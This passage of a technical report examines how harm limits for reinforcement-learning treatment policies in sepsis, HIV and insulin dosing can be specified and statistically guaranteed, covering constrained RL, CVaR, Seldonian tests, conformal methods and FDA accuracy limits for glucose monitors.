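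The limit d is the average number of hazardous decisions allowed per patient. For a patient with twenty decisions, a limit of 2% per decision corresponds to d = 0.4. If the algorithm discounts later harms by 0.99 per step, as it does with rewards, the equivalent d is about 0.36. Because d limits only the average, a policy could meet the 0.4 limit by making two hazardous decisions for one patient in five and none for the rest. The algorithm also enforces the limit only as estimated from its training data, so showing that it holds for new patients requires a separate statistical guarantee.

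Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, use a stricter constraint, which applies to the whole course of treatment:

> Pr(the patient stays within the safe range at all times) ≥ 1 − α

One sepsis policy has to keep lactate at or below 8.5 mmol/L, but it checks the patient only at certain times, and lactate can pass the limit in between. To prevent this, the method lowers the limit at each check by the amount lactate might rise before the next one. For example, if lactate could rise by 1.5 mmol/L in that time, it must be no higher than 7.0 at the check. A longer gap requires a larger reduction, so the policy also chooses when to make the next check.

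The risks at successive checks add up, so each interval gets a small share of α. With at most K intervals, the method allows a failure probability of α/(2K) for each check and another α/(2K) for an unexpectedly large change before the next check. If α is 5% and K is 8, each of these is about 0.3%.

Wang and colleagues tested two constrained algorithms with up to eight intervals. When the algorithms chose the timing of checks, 100% and 99.6% of simulated courses were safe, compared with 0.6% and 4.6% when checks were evenly spaced. However, the main simulator represented a single patient, and the tests used a fixed allowance instead of the one in the mathematical proof. The algorithm with 99.6% safety also scored only 16% on a measure of whether it intensified treatment appropriately, so keeping one measurement in range did not ensure good care.

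A regulator could set both the lactate limit and α, and clinicians would understand both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their limit of 8.5 is permissive, since levels above 4 are associated with much higher mortality. Under the policy with 100% safety, average lactate was 6.2. A limit of 4 would be more meaningful, but many patients with severe sepsis may already be above it when treatment starts. The specification would need a different rule for them, such as a deadline for bringing lactate down.

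### Harm compared with another treatment

In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) define harm by comparison with a reference treatment, because a patient can do badly even on the best available treatment, or do well when another might have worked better. The *harm rate* is the share of patients in a given state whose outcome would be worse under the chosen treatment than under the reference.

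They illustrate this with four imaginary patients who each face two choices between surgery and medication. Surgery has the better average both times, and always choosing it gives a total outcome of 30, but in half of the cases it leaves patients worse off than medication would. Using surgery only for the first choice lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

Li and colleagues show that such a policy can be trained with either a penalty β on the harm rate or an explicit limit δ, and that both methods give the same policy if β and δ correspond. Their experiments use the penalty. On records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, a policy that ignored harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%. A penalty of β = 3 lowered the outcome to 5.32 and the harm rate to 12%, and β = 7 lowered them to 5.10 and 6.5%. The treatments in the records did worse on both measures, with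 an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38%.

δ would be the easier of the two numbers for a regulator to set. With an adjustment for discounting over time, it could express a rule such as "at most 10% of patients may do worse than they would have on standard treatment". This is close to what many people mean by harm, though it counts a trivial loss the same as a severe one. Li and colleagues also define a *harm value*, which measures the size of the loss.

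The main obstacle is that nobody can observe the same patient's outcome under both treatments. The harm rate depends on how closely the two outcomes are correlated, written ρ, and no amount of patient data can reveal this. In the simplest case, with normally distributed outcomes, the formula is:

> harm rate = Φ((m′ − m)/σ), where σ² = s² + s′² − 2ρss′

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen treatment, m′ and s′ are those under the reference, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the chosen treatment is 10 points better on average and both standard deviations are 20. The harm rate is 36% if ρ is 0, but 13% if ρ is 0.9. Even with the same data, whether the treatment meets a 20% limit therefore depends on the value assumed for ρ.

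Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several values of ρ. A cautious regulator could require the limit to hold for every plausible value. Their HIV results are hard to interpret because the policy that ignored harm has exactly the same harm rate for ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1, although the formula makes that rate depend on ρ.

### Training for the worst outcomes

Instead of defining particular hazards, developers can train a policy to improve its worst results. The usual measure is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, the average outcome in the worst stated fraction of cases. For a return Z and a fraction α:

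> CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F_Z⁻¹(u) du

F_Z⁻¹(u) is the quantile of the return at level u, so the formula averages the quantiles at levels from 0 to α. The distributional methods in the previous section already estimate these quantiles.

In a simple example, dose A returns 100 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise, while dose B always returns 70. The average for A is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, so ordinary training selects A. At α = 10%, the worst cases for A are exactly those that return −100, so its CVaR is −100. B's CVaR is 70, so training on CVaR selects B.

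The result depends on α. When α is 20%, half of the worst 20% of A's outcomes return −100 and half return 100, so A's CVaR is 0. The two doses have the same CVaR when α is two-thirds, and A's is higher above that. Clinically, α is the share of patients whose outcomes the training tries to improve. Training with a small α protects the few who do worst and ignores any benefit to the rest.

CVaR adds nothing, however, if the only reward is for survival. Suppose 30% of patients die under one policy and 40% under another, with a score of 100 for survival and 0 for death. At α = 10%, everyone in the worst tenth dies under both policies, so both have a CVaR of 0. If α is larger than the death rates, the policy with fewer deaths has the higher CVaR, but it also has the higher average. CVaR can change the choice between sepsis policies only if the reward includes more detailed outcomes, such as organ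 damage or time in shock.

The risk measure can be applied at every decision or once to the whole course of treatment. Some methods take the worst tenth of outcomes again at every decision. Over fifty decisions, this is far more pessimistic than looking once at the worst tenth of patients, and the chosen α no longer describes any group of patients. In *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) apply the measure once, to the return from the whole course of treatment, which requires the policy to keep track of the reward so far.

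Their method works for *spectral risk measures*, a family that gives each quantile its own weight, with at least as much weight on worse outcomes as on better ones. One member is a mixture of the average and CVaR:

> ω × (average return) + (1 − ω) × CVaR_α

Moghimi and Ku tested this in a simulator of HIV treatment, in which a policy chooses doses of two drugs every 20 days for 1,000 days. They set α = 0.1 and ω = 0.4, so the worst tenth of outcomes had more influence than the average. With these settings, dose A in the example would score −28 and dose B would score 70.

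The policies learned from fixed records. Their scores are scaled so that random treatment gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100. Adding the mixture to an existing algorithm raised its average score from 71.8 to 76.0 and its score in the worst tenth from 37.3 to 43.7. Two methods that apply the risk measure at every step scored 1.9 and 10.9 in the worst tenth, although they also differ in other ways.

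The same change worked less well in a simulation of a hopping robot, where it lowered the average score and reduced the score in the worst fifth from 56.6 to 43.4. Moghimi and Ku suggest that noisy estimates caused this, because the lowest quantiles are estimated from the fewest samples. Treatment policies would have the same problem, since the worst outcomes may involve only a few dozen patients.

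Developers or regulators could set α and ω, but these determine only how much the worst outcomes matter, not how bad those outcomes may be. A limit on harm would also require a minimum score, such as an average of at least 40 in the worst tenth.

### Staying close to recorded treatments

The fourth method discourages the policy, during training, from choosing treatments that have little support in the records. Moghimi and Ku do this by requiring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and recorded practice to stay below a number ε. But their algorithm replaces ε with a weight that the developer tunes, which turns the limit back into a penalty. Even if ε were kept as a limit, clinicians would find it hard to interpret.

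Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, use a measure that is easier to understand. Their policy controls a pump that supports a failing heart, and its task is to reduce the pump's level gradually as the patient recovers. From the records of 379 patients, they estimate the density p(s, a), which is high if many recorded decisions resemble taking action a in state s. Training then uses an adjusted reward:

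> adjusted reward = reward − λ × (τ − log p(s, a))

The policy loses points when the log density is below the threshold τ and gains points when it is above. Tumay and colleagues set τ at the 35th percentile for the patient data. If that percentile refers to the recorded decisions, about a third of the clinicians' decisions would count as too unusual. A regulator could set such a percentile, and it is fairly clear that it limits how rare a decision can be before training penalizes it. But λ still determines how strongly the policy avoids rare decisions, so this is also a penalty.

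The policy scored 0.687 on a measure of blood pressure, heart rate and pulse strength, compared with 0.557 for clinicians' decisions and 0.530 for the best competing method. It also made far fewer abrupt changes to the pump level. These results all come from six-hour runs in a simulator that the researchers trained on the same patient records, and such a simulator is least reliable where those records are sparse. Abiomed, which makes such pumps, funded part of the work and employs one of the authors.

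Staying close to the data reduces one source of error, but common treatments are not always safe. In the AI Clinician's data, clinicians gave almost no treatment in 54% of decisions about patients with very low blood pressure. A density limit would not discourage that choice, because it is well supported in the data. The limit would be more useful against untried choices, such as minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Developers therefore need a separate limit on hazards.

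### Checking the dose before giving it

Training can also be combined with a check when each decision is made. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for insulin. Every three minutes, its controller predicts the risk that each of several doses will soon lead to a safety violation, such as dangerously low glucose. It rules out any dose with a predicted risk above R_max, a cap the user sets, and picks the best of the rest. In simulations, glucose stayed in range 82.0% of the time for ten virtual adults and 71.6% for ten virtual adolescents.

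R_max, the highest short-term risk that any single dose may carry, is easy to explain to a clinician. It would have to be very low because the controller makes 480 decisions a day, and the cap is only as good as the risk predictions behind it. But if every dose is above the cap, the controller gives the one with the lowest predicted risk, however high that is. There may be no better option when an insulin pump's user is asleep, but in intensive care the same situation could be a reason to call a clinician.

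## When does a threshold carry a statistical guarantee?

None of the methods in the previous section can show that a limit on harm will hold for new patients, but two other families of methods try to. *Seldonian algorithms* test whether a policy stays within a limit on harm before releasing it, so they suit safety margins. *Conformal methods* use past cases to set a cut-off with a known error rate, so they suit trust margins. Both work with a finite number of patients, but they depend on assumptions that hospital data can easily violate.

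### One test, or no new policy

In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, introduced Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of harm, g, scaled so that any value above 0 breaks the limit, and a permitted failure probability, δ. The algorithm must then satisfy:

> Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

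Here D is the data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the policy it produces from D. As with any confidence level, the probability is over repeated samples of data. Users only have to recognise harm when it appears in a record, without knowing which policies are dangerous or how large a penalty would prevent them.

The usual design splits the data in two. The algorithm uses the first part to choose one candidate policy predicted to perform well and pass the test, then tests it once on the second part. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the existing treatment continues.

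An earlier paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), explains why only one candidate is tested. Its method guarded against a fall in expected return. If an algorithm tests two bad policies on the same data, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance of releasing a bad policy can reach 10%. The risk would be far higher in a search through thousands of policies. Thomas and colleagues therefore used a fifth of the records to choose the candidate and kept the rest to test it.

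The guarantee limits how often the algorithm releases an unsafe policy, not what share of the released policies are unsafe. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run the algorithm on their own records with δ = 0.05, and every candidate is unsafe. About 50 could pass by luck, and every released policy would then be unsafe. An algorithm that always returns "no solution found" also satisfies the guarantee.

Retraining weakens the guarantee further, because each run has its own chance of error. The 2015 paper gave 2δ as the limit on the total chance of error over k runs, and Thomas (2017) corrected it to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05 and monthly retraining, the limit for a year is 60%. To keep the yearly limit at 5%, each run would need a δ of about 0.004.

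### A worked safety test

The simplest safety test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to independent outcomes that lie between 0 and 1. If the observed rate of harm in n cases is p̂, then:

> upper bound = p̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Suppose a hospital tests a policy on 1,000 independent cases and finds harm in 20 of them, or 2%. With δ = 0.05, the margin is √(2.996/2,000), or about 3.9 percentage points, so the upper bound is about 5.9%. The policy passes a limit of 6% but fails a limit of 5%, although the observed rate is well below both. At the same observed rate, it would need 1,665 cases to pass the 5% limit. If the hospital retrained monthly and used the stricter δ of 0.4%, the bound on the original 1,000 cases would rise to 7.2%, and the policy would also fail the 6% limit.

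The result also depends on the choice of bound. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative when harm is rare, and an exact binomial calculation on the same 20 cases gives an upper bound of about 2.9%. A specification should name the test in advance, because a developer could otherwise try several and report the most favourable result.

Some tests gain precision by making an extra assumption, such as Student's t-test, which treats the sample mean as normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption of this kind. The 2015 paper compared three tests on simulated data with a few very large values, allowing each a 5% error rate. The test without such an assumption made no errors in 100,000 trials, so it was far more cautious than necessary. The t-test's error rate started below 5% and approached it as the samples grew,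 while the error rate of a bootstrap method, which repeatedly resamples the data, stayed near 5% throughout.

The hospital's calculation also assumes that the candidate policy chose the treatments in the 1,000 cases. If clinicians chose them, the developer must first reweight the records by importance sampling, which makes the bound much less precise.

### The insulin experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on insulin dosing with a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The policy was a simple calculator for the dose before a meal:

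> dose = (blood glucose − 108)/CF + (grams of carbohydrate in the meal)/CR

Glucose is in mg/dL, and CF and CR are settings that a physician adjusts for each patient. The simulated physician proposed a CR between 8.5 and 11 and a CF between 10 and 15. Each day of data used a CR and CF chosen at random from those ranges, with three meals of random size and timing. The algorithm could then replace the physician's ranges with one of 27 narrower options, each covering a quarter of the original area.

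The harm measure was a penalty, averaged over the day, that grew with the square of the shortfall below 108 mg/dL, so severe lows counted most. The expected harm under the new settings had to be no higher than under the physician's settings, with δ = 0.05. With only 27 options, the researchers tested each one on all the data instead of holding some back. To allow for this, they divided δ by 28, which gave each test a permitted error probability of about 0.18%. They used t-tests, so the algorithm was quasi-Seldonian.

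They ran 200 trials on one simulated adult and compared the results with those of a standard algorithm that had no safety test. The standard algorithm always proposed new settings. When data were limited, these often made low blood sugar more common, even though the algorithm's reward penalised it. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never proposed settings that made low blood sugar more common. It sometimes found new settings after one month of data, and always did after about five months.

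The benefit came mainly in the early weeks, when the quasi-Seldonian algorithm mostly left the treatment unchanged while the standard algorithm sometimes made it worse. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to propose new settings frequently at about day 75, by which time the standard algorithm's error rate had fallen to around 5%.

Time spent with high blood sugar increased, since the limit didn't cover it. When the researchers limited time with high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned "no solution found" in all 32 trials. This was correct, because each of the 27 options either broke the new limit or lowered the expected return. In further tests on ten simulated adults with several definitions of harm, the rate of unsafe changes stayed well below 5%.

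The limit in these tests was relative to the physician's settings. If those settings cause frequent lows, new settings that cause just as many will pass, so a regulator might also want an absolute limit.

The guarantee also applied to the individual patient, because all the data came from the patient whose treatment might change. This is feasible in diabetes, where each patient provides new data every day. A patient with sepsis may be in intensive care for less than a week, so a guarantee for sepsis requires pooling data from many patients.

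Even in diabetes, the amount of data can be a problem. A later tutorial, the Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, used 2,500 simulated days from one patient, or nearly seven years. When its algorithm could choose the size of the new range of settings, it shrank the range until only a few days of data fell within it. The developers fixed this by setting the size in advance.

### Setting a threshold from 99 cases

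Conformal prediction starts with a trained model and a *calibration set*, a separate group of cases with known outcomes. Suppose a model predicts a sepsis patient's lactate four hours ahead, and the developer wants the true value to fall outside the reported range at most 10% of the time. The developer runs the model on 99 calibration patients, sorts the 99 errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, which might be 1.5 mmol/L. For each new patient, the software reports the prediction plus or minus 1.5.

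This works if the new patient is *exchangeable* with the other 99, which means that every ordering of the 100 patients is equally likely. The new patient's error then has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 90th smallest calibration error only if it is among the largest ten, which has a probability of 10%. A poor model has the same error rate as a good one, but its range is wider.

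*Conformal risk control* extends the idea to other errors. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, explain the general method. When each case has a loss between 0 and 1, the developer chooses the least cautious threshold that satisfies:

> (total loss on the n calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator is the largest possible loss on the new case. With 99 cases and α = 10%, the total loss can be at most 9, because (9 + 1)/100 is exactly 10%.

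The same rule can set a trust margin. Suppose the software shows a dose only when its epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold, and the loss is 1 if it shows a hazardous dose and 0 otherwise. The developer raises the threshold as far as possible while the software would show a hazardous dose for at most 9 of the 99 calibration patients. The chance that it shows a hazardous dose for the next patient is then at most 10%.

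That 10% is a share of all patients, including those the software hands over. If the software shows a dose for only 20 patients in 100, half of those doses could be hazardous. Clinicians need to know what share of the displayed doses are hazardous, which is called the *false discovery rate*. This is harder to control because the standard rule requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, and the false discovery rate can rise. For example, if 2 of 20 displayed doses are hazardous and a stricter threshold removes 10 harmless ones, the rate goes from 10% to 20%.

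Prinster and colleagues developed a version without this requirement. It starts from the safest threshold and loosens it step by step, stopping before the estimated loss first exceeds the limit. They tested it on a language model's answers to medical questions, using it to remove claims with low confidence scores. It kept the share of false claims at or below the target and retained at least as many true claims as two earlier methods. Its guarantee is slightly weaker than the standard one because the error can exceed α by an amount that depends on how far the threshold moves when one calibration case changes.

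The conformal guarantee also has no δ. Its 10% limit applies to the average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so the error rate from a particular set can be higher. With 99 cases, about 6% of calibration sets would produce a threshold with a true error rate above 15%. Conformal methods can work with so little data because they only limit this average. A 2% limit needs at least 49 calibration cases with no losses, compared with 149 to show the limit at 95% confidence. A safety margin that specifies a confidence level therefore needs a stricter method, such as Learn Then Test. That method guarantees the limit with a chosen probability, but it kept fewer true claims in the test on medical questions.

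### Which error does SAFER control?

*SAFER* (Shen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal methods to sepsis treatment. Its system uses measurements and clinical notes to predict which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor clinicians gave next. The researchers assume that the treatments given to patients who survived are reliable examples and that those given to patients who died are ambiguous.

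The uncertainty score, κ, is based on this assumption. One part of the system learns from all patients, and another refines its predictions using survivors only. κ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their two sets of predicted probabilities, so it is high when the two parts disagree. A recommendation counts as unreliable if κ is at or above the cut-off c.

SAFER then selects recommendations in three steps:

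1. A simpler model predicts κ from the patient's data.
2. Each new patient gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration patients who had an unreliable recommendation but a lower predicted κ than the new patient. A low p-value is evidence that the new recommendation is reliable.
3. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all m new patients and finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most αr/m. The system recommends treatment for those r patients.

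For example, suppose three of ten new patients have p-values of 0.004, 0.015 and 0.028, and the other seven have p-values above 0.1. With α = 10%, the third smallest p-value must be at most 0.03. It is 0.028, so the system makes three recommendations.

The procedure controls the expected share of selected recommendations whose κ is at or above c, but not deaths, hazardous doses or wrong treatments. Shen and colleagues write that clinicians can trust the expected fraction of incorrect recommendations to stay within the limit, but this follows only if a recommendation is incorrect exactly when its κ is at or above c. Both parts of the system could agree on a harmful dose, especially if clinicians often gave it to patients who survived.

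The statistical procedure may also be unnecessary for this error. κ depends only on the outputs of the two parts, and both can run on a new patient before anyone knows the outcome. The software could therefore calculate κ and apply the cut-off directly, so there would be no error to control.

In tests on two databases of intensive care records, the share of selected recommendations that were unreliable stayed within the chosen limit, α. However, the researchers trained the model that predicts κ on the calibration and test sets, so the result is weaker evidence about patients the model has never seen. With a strict cut-off of c = 0.1, the system selected almost none of the reliable recommendations until α reached 0.7, which allows up to 70% of selected recommendations to be unreliable. With looser cut-offs, it selected nearly all of them at a much lower α. The researchers acknowledge that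 there is no accepted value at which two distributions differ meaningfully, so a regulator could understand α but would have no clinical basis for choosing c.

### Patients who are not exchangeable

Successive decisions about one patient are not exchangeable with decisions about other patients. If patients average 13 decisions each, a calibration set of 99 decisions might come from only eight patients, and it would contain much less information than 99 decisions from different patients would. The developer can avoid this by treating each patient as one case or by sampling one decision per patient.

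A guarantee is harder to extend to a new hospital, where the mix of patients may differ. Suppose 20% of the calibration patients were in septic shock, and the software made errors in 20% of those cases and 7.5% of the others, for an overall error rate of 10%. In a hospital where 40% of patients are in shock, the same error rates within each group would give an overall rate of 12.5%.

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods for such shifts. One reweights the calibration cases to match the new patient mix, which here means doubling the weight of patients in shock. It works only if the error rate within each group stays the same, so it can't correct for a new treatment protocol. Another adjusts the threshold continuously as outcomes arrive, but sepsis outcomes may take days, and the threshold can be wrong in the meantime. A third sets the threshold for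 the worst population within a stated distance of the calibration data. This makes the software more cautious everywhere, and someone still has to choose the distance.

Seldonian tests depend on a similar assumption. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh warn that the tests' guarantees are only approximate if patients respond differently to treatment over time.

### Average and individual coverage

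Even with exchangeable patients, the conformal guarantee holds only on average across patients. *Coverage* is the probability that the reported range contains the true value. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) distinguishes *marginal* coverage, which holds on average, from *conditional* coverage, which holds for each kind of patient. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) gives the example of a doctor whose statements are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. This is possible if patients under 25 make up 5% of the total and the doctor is always right about the rest.

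Without assumptions about the data distribution, a method that guarantees coverage for each individual patient must report infinitely wide ranges when patients differ on a continuous measurement such as blood pressure. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) proposes an intermediate guarantee that is achievable with a finite sample and gives some protection against uneven coverage. It also points out that conformal prediction may fail to give reliable ranges for individuals if the underlying model is poor.

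A more familiar option is to calibrate separately for groups chosen in advance, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) confirms that this is possible for large groups. But the patients who most need protection may be in a small group. In the AI Clinician's data, mean arterial pressure was below 55 mm Hg in about 3% of decisions, so 1,000 calibration decisions would include about 30 such decisions. A 2% limit for that group needs at least 49 such decisions, even if none goes wrong, or roughly 1,660 decisions in all. The invented specification in the first section had a limit for this group, which an average guarantee over all patients would not support.

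### Harm that the records miss

Both families of methods treat the recorded harm as the true harm. In the Hoeffding example, suppose the records captured only half of the harmful events. The 5.9% bound would still hold for recorded harm, but the bound on actual harm would be about 11.7%. More data would not fix this, because events would be missing from the new records at the same rate. The developer could have clinicians review a random sample of cases to estimate how many events are missing, then adjust the bound for that estimate and its uncertainty.

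Another approach is to choose a harm that is easy to record. A hazardous dose, defined by blood pressure and drug level, can be identified when the dose is chosen, whereas a death that a different dose would have prevented cannot. A guarantee about hazardous doses is therefore easier to verify, but how well it protects patients depends on how well "hazardous" is defined. SAFER takes a third approach and gives less weight in training to uncertain treatment labels, most of which come from patients who died. This may improve the model, but it doesn't show that the survivors' labels were right. Shen and colleagues list missing labels and hidden confounders among the unsolved problems.

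### When the policy changes the data

A new policy chooses different treatments from those in the calibration data, so the old error rate may not apply to it. *Conformal policy control*, the main method in the paper by Prinster and colleagues, deals with this by limiting how far the new policy can depart from one already known to be safe:

> controlled policy ∝ min( new policy, β × safe policy )

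The formula applies to the probability of each treatment. Suppose the safe policy gives a high dose with 2% probability and a low dose with 98%, while the new policy gives them with 60% and 40%. If β is 5, the high dose is capped at 10% and the low dose stays at 40%. These probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 100%, so the controlled policy gives the high dose 20% of the time. As β increases, the controlled policy moves from the safe policy toward the new one.

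The method reweights the safe policy's records to estimate the harm at each β, starting with small values of β and stopping before the estimate exceeds α. The user therefore chooses a limit on harm instead of a penalty or a distance. As with the threshold for medical answers, the guarantee allows a small excess over α. It also assumes exact weights, which the researchers had to approximate.

In one test, the method kept the rate of constraint violations at the 20% limit while a model chose which records to learn from, including records of healthcare use. In another test, which simulated the design of biological molecules, the share of invalid proposals eventually exceeded 80% without the method. Neither test involved treating patients.

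For sepsis, the first obstacle is finding a safe policy to use as the reference. In the AI Clinician's data, usual care left low blood pressure untreated far more often than a 2% limit would allow, so it could not be the reference for that hazard. The controlled policy also chooses doses partly at random, which clinicians may not accept outside a trial.

The patients may change too. If a policy starts vasopressors earlier, fewer patients will develop very low blood pressure, and those who still do may be the hardest to treat. The method in *Performative Risk Control* is designed for cases where using a threshold changes the population. It begins with a threshold known to be safe, such as one that hands every patient to a clinician, collects data under it, and then loosens it in steps. Each new threshold must satisfy:

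> observed risk + statistical margin + τ × (change in threshold) ≤ α

The last term allows for the population's reaction, and τ must be larger than the strongest reaction the developer expects. For example, suppose α is 10%, the observed risk at the proposed threshold is 5%, and the statistical margin is 3 percentage points. That leaves 2 points for the reaction, so with τ = 0.5 the threshold can move by at most 0.04 before the hospital has to collect new data.

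If τ is large enough, every threshold along the way stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. Li, Chen and colleagues demonstrated the method on credit default predictions, where a bank's lending rules can change how people behave. They acknowledge that the true strength of this reaction is usually unknown and suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the field. A hospital would have to make that estimate before seeing how clinicians and patients respond to the policy.

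## Which numerical limits have regulators already set?

A statistical test needs a limit to test against. US regulators have set such limits in most detail for continuous glucose monitors, which estimate a person's glucose every few minutes from a sensor under the skin. A monitor doesn't choose treatment, but it can send its readings straight to software that doses insulin, so a wrong reading can cause a wrong dose. The rule for the dosing software is much less specific.

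### The rule for glucose monitors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the limits in *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022), which added section 862.1355 to title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They are *special controls*, the requirements that US regulation attaches to a type of moderate-risk device. A monitor must meet them to stay out of the highest-risk class and use the lighter 510(k) route to market, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA (2026) was still applying the rule in June 2026, when it reviewed two Dexcom monitors.

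The manufacturer must run a clinical study that compares the glucose monitor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. Most of the limits concern accuracy. In each glucose range, a specified percentage of readings must be close to the laboratory value, and a higher percentage must fall within a wider margin.

The monitor must never read below 70 mg/dL when blood glucose is above 180, or above 180 when blood glucose is below 70. The second error could lead someone whose glucose is already low to take more insulin.

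The rule also limits how often readings may show glucose moving in the wrong direction. When glucose is falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute, at most 1% of readings may show it rising by more than 1 mg/dL a minute. An equivalent limit applies to readings that show a fall during a fast rise.

The table gives the accuracy limits and the results for two monitors. Innolitics, a website that reproduces FDA's device records, lists the results for the Dexcom G6, the first monitor under the rule. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* gives those for a newer model, the Dexcom G7 15 Day. In every row, the lower one-sided 95% confidence bound must exceed the limit.

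| Monitor reading (mg/dL) | Required closeness to the blood value | Limit | Dexcom G6, lower bound | Dexcom G7 15 Day, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | Within 15 mg/dL | 85% | 85.4% | 89.3% |
| 70 to 180 | Within 15% | 70% | 71.4% | 83.0% |
| Above 180 | Within 15% | 80% | 82.8% | 85.4% |
| Below 70 | Within 40 mg/dL | 98% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| 70 to 180 | Within 40% | 99% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
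| Above 180 | Within 40% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Whole range | Within 20% | 87% | 88.2% | 92.0% |

The G6 passed every limit by less than 3 percentage points. FDA wrote the rule in response to Dexcom's application for that device, so the limits may partly reflect what the best available monitor could do. The rule does not derive them from an acceptable rate of harm to patients. The limits have nonetheless become a reference point outside the United States, where *Consensus statement on standardizing CGM evaluation metrics in Latin America* advises clinicians to prioritize monitors that meet them.

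Separate limits for each glucose range prevent good accuracy at normal levels from hiding poor accuracy at low ones. The lowest range is still fairly broad. For the G7 15 Day, 91.5% of readings from 54 to 69 mg/dL were within 15 mg/dL of the blood value, but only 79.0% of readings below 54 mg/dL were. The manufacturer must describe accuracy below 54 mg/dL on the label, but the rule sets no separate accuracy minimum for that range, where low glucose is most dangerous.

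### Why the confidence bound matters

With a limit on the lower bound, a monitor cannot pass just because a small study went well. A common approximation, based on the normal distribution, is:

> lower bound = p̂ − 1.645 × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n )

Here p̂ is the observed share of accurate readings, n is the number of readings, and 1.645 corresponds to one-sided 95% confidence. Suppose 45 of 50 low readings are within 15 mg/dL of the blood value. The observed accuracy of 90% is above the 85% limit, but the margin is 7.0 percentage points, so the lower bound is 83.0% and the monitor fails. With 180 accurate readings out of 200, the observed accuracy is still 90%, but the margin shrinks to 3.5 points, so the lower bound rises to 86.5% and the monitor passes. At 90% observed accuracy, a monitor needs about 100 readings to pass.

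Summaries of the rule can easily omit the bound. *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems* gives the limit without it, as at least 85% of values within 15 mg/dL, which 45 readings out of 50 would satisfy.

### Many readings from few people

The calculation above assumes the readings are independent, but readings from one wearer are not, because a badly placed sensor may read too high all day. In the clinic sessions described in *Comparator Data Characteristics and Testing Procedures for the Clinical Performance Evaluation*, staff measure blood glucose every 5 to 15 minutes, typically for up to 12 hours, so one poor sensor can contribute dozens of errors.

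Statisticians often allow for this by reducing the sample size. If each wearer provides m readings and the correlation between any two of them is r, then:

> effective number of readings = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Suppose the 200 readings came from ten wearers, with 20 readings each and a correlation of 0.2 between readings from the same wearer. The effective sample size is then 200/4.8, or about 42. The lower bound falls from 86.5% to 82.4%, so the monitor no longer passes.

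The adjustment makes a large difference. The study of the G7 15 Day collected 20,255 pairs of readings from 130 wearers, including 2,192 pairs with the monitor below 70. Its reported accuracy in that range was 93.2%. If all 2,192 readings were independent, the lower bound would be about 92.3%. The reported bound is 89.3%, which is roughly what 110 independent readings would give, close to the number of wearers.

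The same summary's figures for narrower ranges imply that about 89.9% of the low readings were accurate, so the 93.2% is not a simple count. The analysis probably gave more equal weight to each wearer, which would also explain the wide margin.

The Eversense 365, whose sensor a clinician inserts for up to a year, falls under a sister regulation, 21 CFR 862.1357. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the device reports that 87.2% of 3,040 low readings from a study of 110 people were within 15 mg/dL, with a lower bound of 86.3%. That 0.9-point margin and those for the other ranges are close to what the formula gives for independent readings. If the low readings were as strongly correlated as those in the Dexcom study, the bound would be about 83%, too low for an 85% limit. The correlation may have been weaker, because the Eversense readings came from clinic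 visits spread over a year. Even so, whether a device like this passes could depend on how the bound is calculated.

The rule for glucose monitors does not specify a statistical method. Some studies use a bootstrap, as *Performance of the Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System in Pregnant Women* did with 5,000 repetitions. A bootstrap accounts for the correlation between readings from the same wearer only if it resamples whole wearers. A safety margin for sepsis dosing would have to specify whether to resample whole patients or individual readings.

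### Limits without a confidence bound

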